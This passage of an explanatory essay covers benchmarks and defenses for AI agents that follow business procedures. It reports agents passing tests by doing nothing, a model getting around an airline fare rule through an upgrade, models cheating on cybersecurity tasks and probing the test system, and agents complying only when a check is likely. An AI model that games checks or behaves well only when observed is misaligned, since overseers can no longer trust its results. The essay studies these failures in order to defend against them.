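With q at 5%, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds 64% of the time. An agent that looks reliable in a single conversation may therefore be too unreliable for a company that lets people call back. The simulated customers in *τ-bench* mostly want ordinary service, so its scores are a poor guide to how agents handle someone trying to deceive them.

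The test judges an agent largely by whether the company's database ends up in the right state. When the agent should refuse a request, the right state is an unchanged database, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks. Checking only results misses this failure, just as checking only steps misses the expired card.

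A successor, *τ²-bench*, includes a case that is harder to classify. The airline's policy forbids changes to flights on its cheapest tickets but lets customers upgrade to another class. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded a distressed customer's ticket and then changed the flights. This was scored as a failure because the correct response under the test was a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) called the solution legitimate but noted that clever ways around a constraint can count as gaming in other settings.

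Whether the upgrade was gaming depends on the rule's purpose. If the airline wants people to pay more for flexible tickets, the upgrade served that purpose, because the customer did pay more. If it wants to stop late changes to cheap seats, the customer got around the rule in two permitted steps. The purpose isn't clear from the written procedure, so an agent could reasonably ask the airline.

*SOPBench* (2025) comes closer to a full check of a script. It turns written procedures from seven areas of customer service into graphs of functions, some of which an agent has to call before others, and uses code to verify that the agent followed the procedures. Several strong models of the time passed only 30% to 50% of the tests, and adversarial prompts could easily get agents to overlook the procedures. Newer models very likely score higher, but a higher score with cooperative customers wouldn't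 show that they resist adversarial prompts.

### Defenses

Checking both steps and results closes the simplest loopholes. Checking the steps detects an agent that does nothing, and checking the result detects the expired card. Neither check detects the money stolen from the coat, because the theft harms someone neither check covers. A judge that evaluates single actions would probably detect it.

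Evidence that an agent completed a step should come from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the restaurant's bank record for a payment or a message from the reviewer for an approval. The judge that grades an agent after training should also differ from the one that rewarded it during training, because a judge with the same blind spots would make the same mistakes. An agent also needs independent evidence when it deals with other people. For example, it can work out what a restaurant bill should be from its order and the menu before it sees the bill.

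Such checks cost time, and a designer may only be able to make some of them. Suppose an agent gains g points by skipping a payment that nobody checks, and loses f points if a check reveals it. Skipping doesn't pay on average when the probability of a check is above

g / (g + f)

If g is 2 and f is 48, checking slightly more than 4% of meals is enough, assuming the checks are always accurate. Checking also gives the agent a reason to pay only while somebody might be checking.

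Explicit prohibitions take less effort, and good evidence shows that they reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no prohibition, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%.

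Even so, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and the prohibition increased cheating in four. Models also cheated differently, searching the web for answers less and probing the system that ran the test more. A restaurant agent told never to use an expired card might likewise try some other worthless form of payment. These were hacking tasks, in which looking for a way around an obstacle is part of the job, so the rates may be lower for errands.

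The shift raises the question of whether a prohibition stops agents from taking shortcuts that nobody thought to list. Efroni (2026) offers a way to study this in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planting shortcuts in computer tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one, and varying how much the instructions reveal about them. A script's designer could similarly put an expired card next to a valid one in the agent's wallet and check which it uses.

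Varying the scripts addresses a different cause. If every card works in the simulated restaurants where an agent trains, handing over a card and paying the owner always happen together, and the agent can't learn that only one of them matters. Training should include expired cards, wrong bills and broken card readers, and give credit only when the owner receives the right amount. None of the experiments described here tested this directly. The results from How2Everything suggest that adding topics may not be enough, since science alone did almost as well as all 14 topics. The useful variation is in cases where an agent can perform a step without achieving its purpose, and a designer has to know how this can happen before building it into the training.
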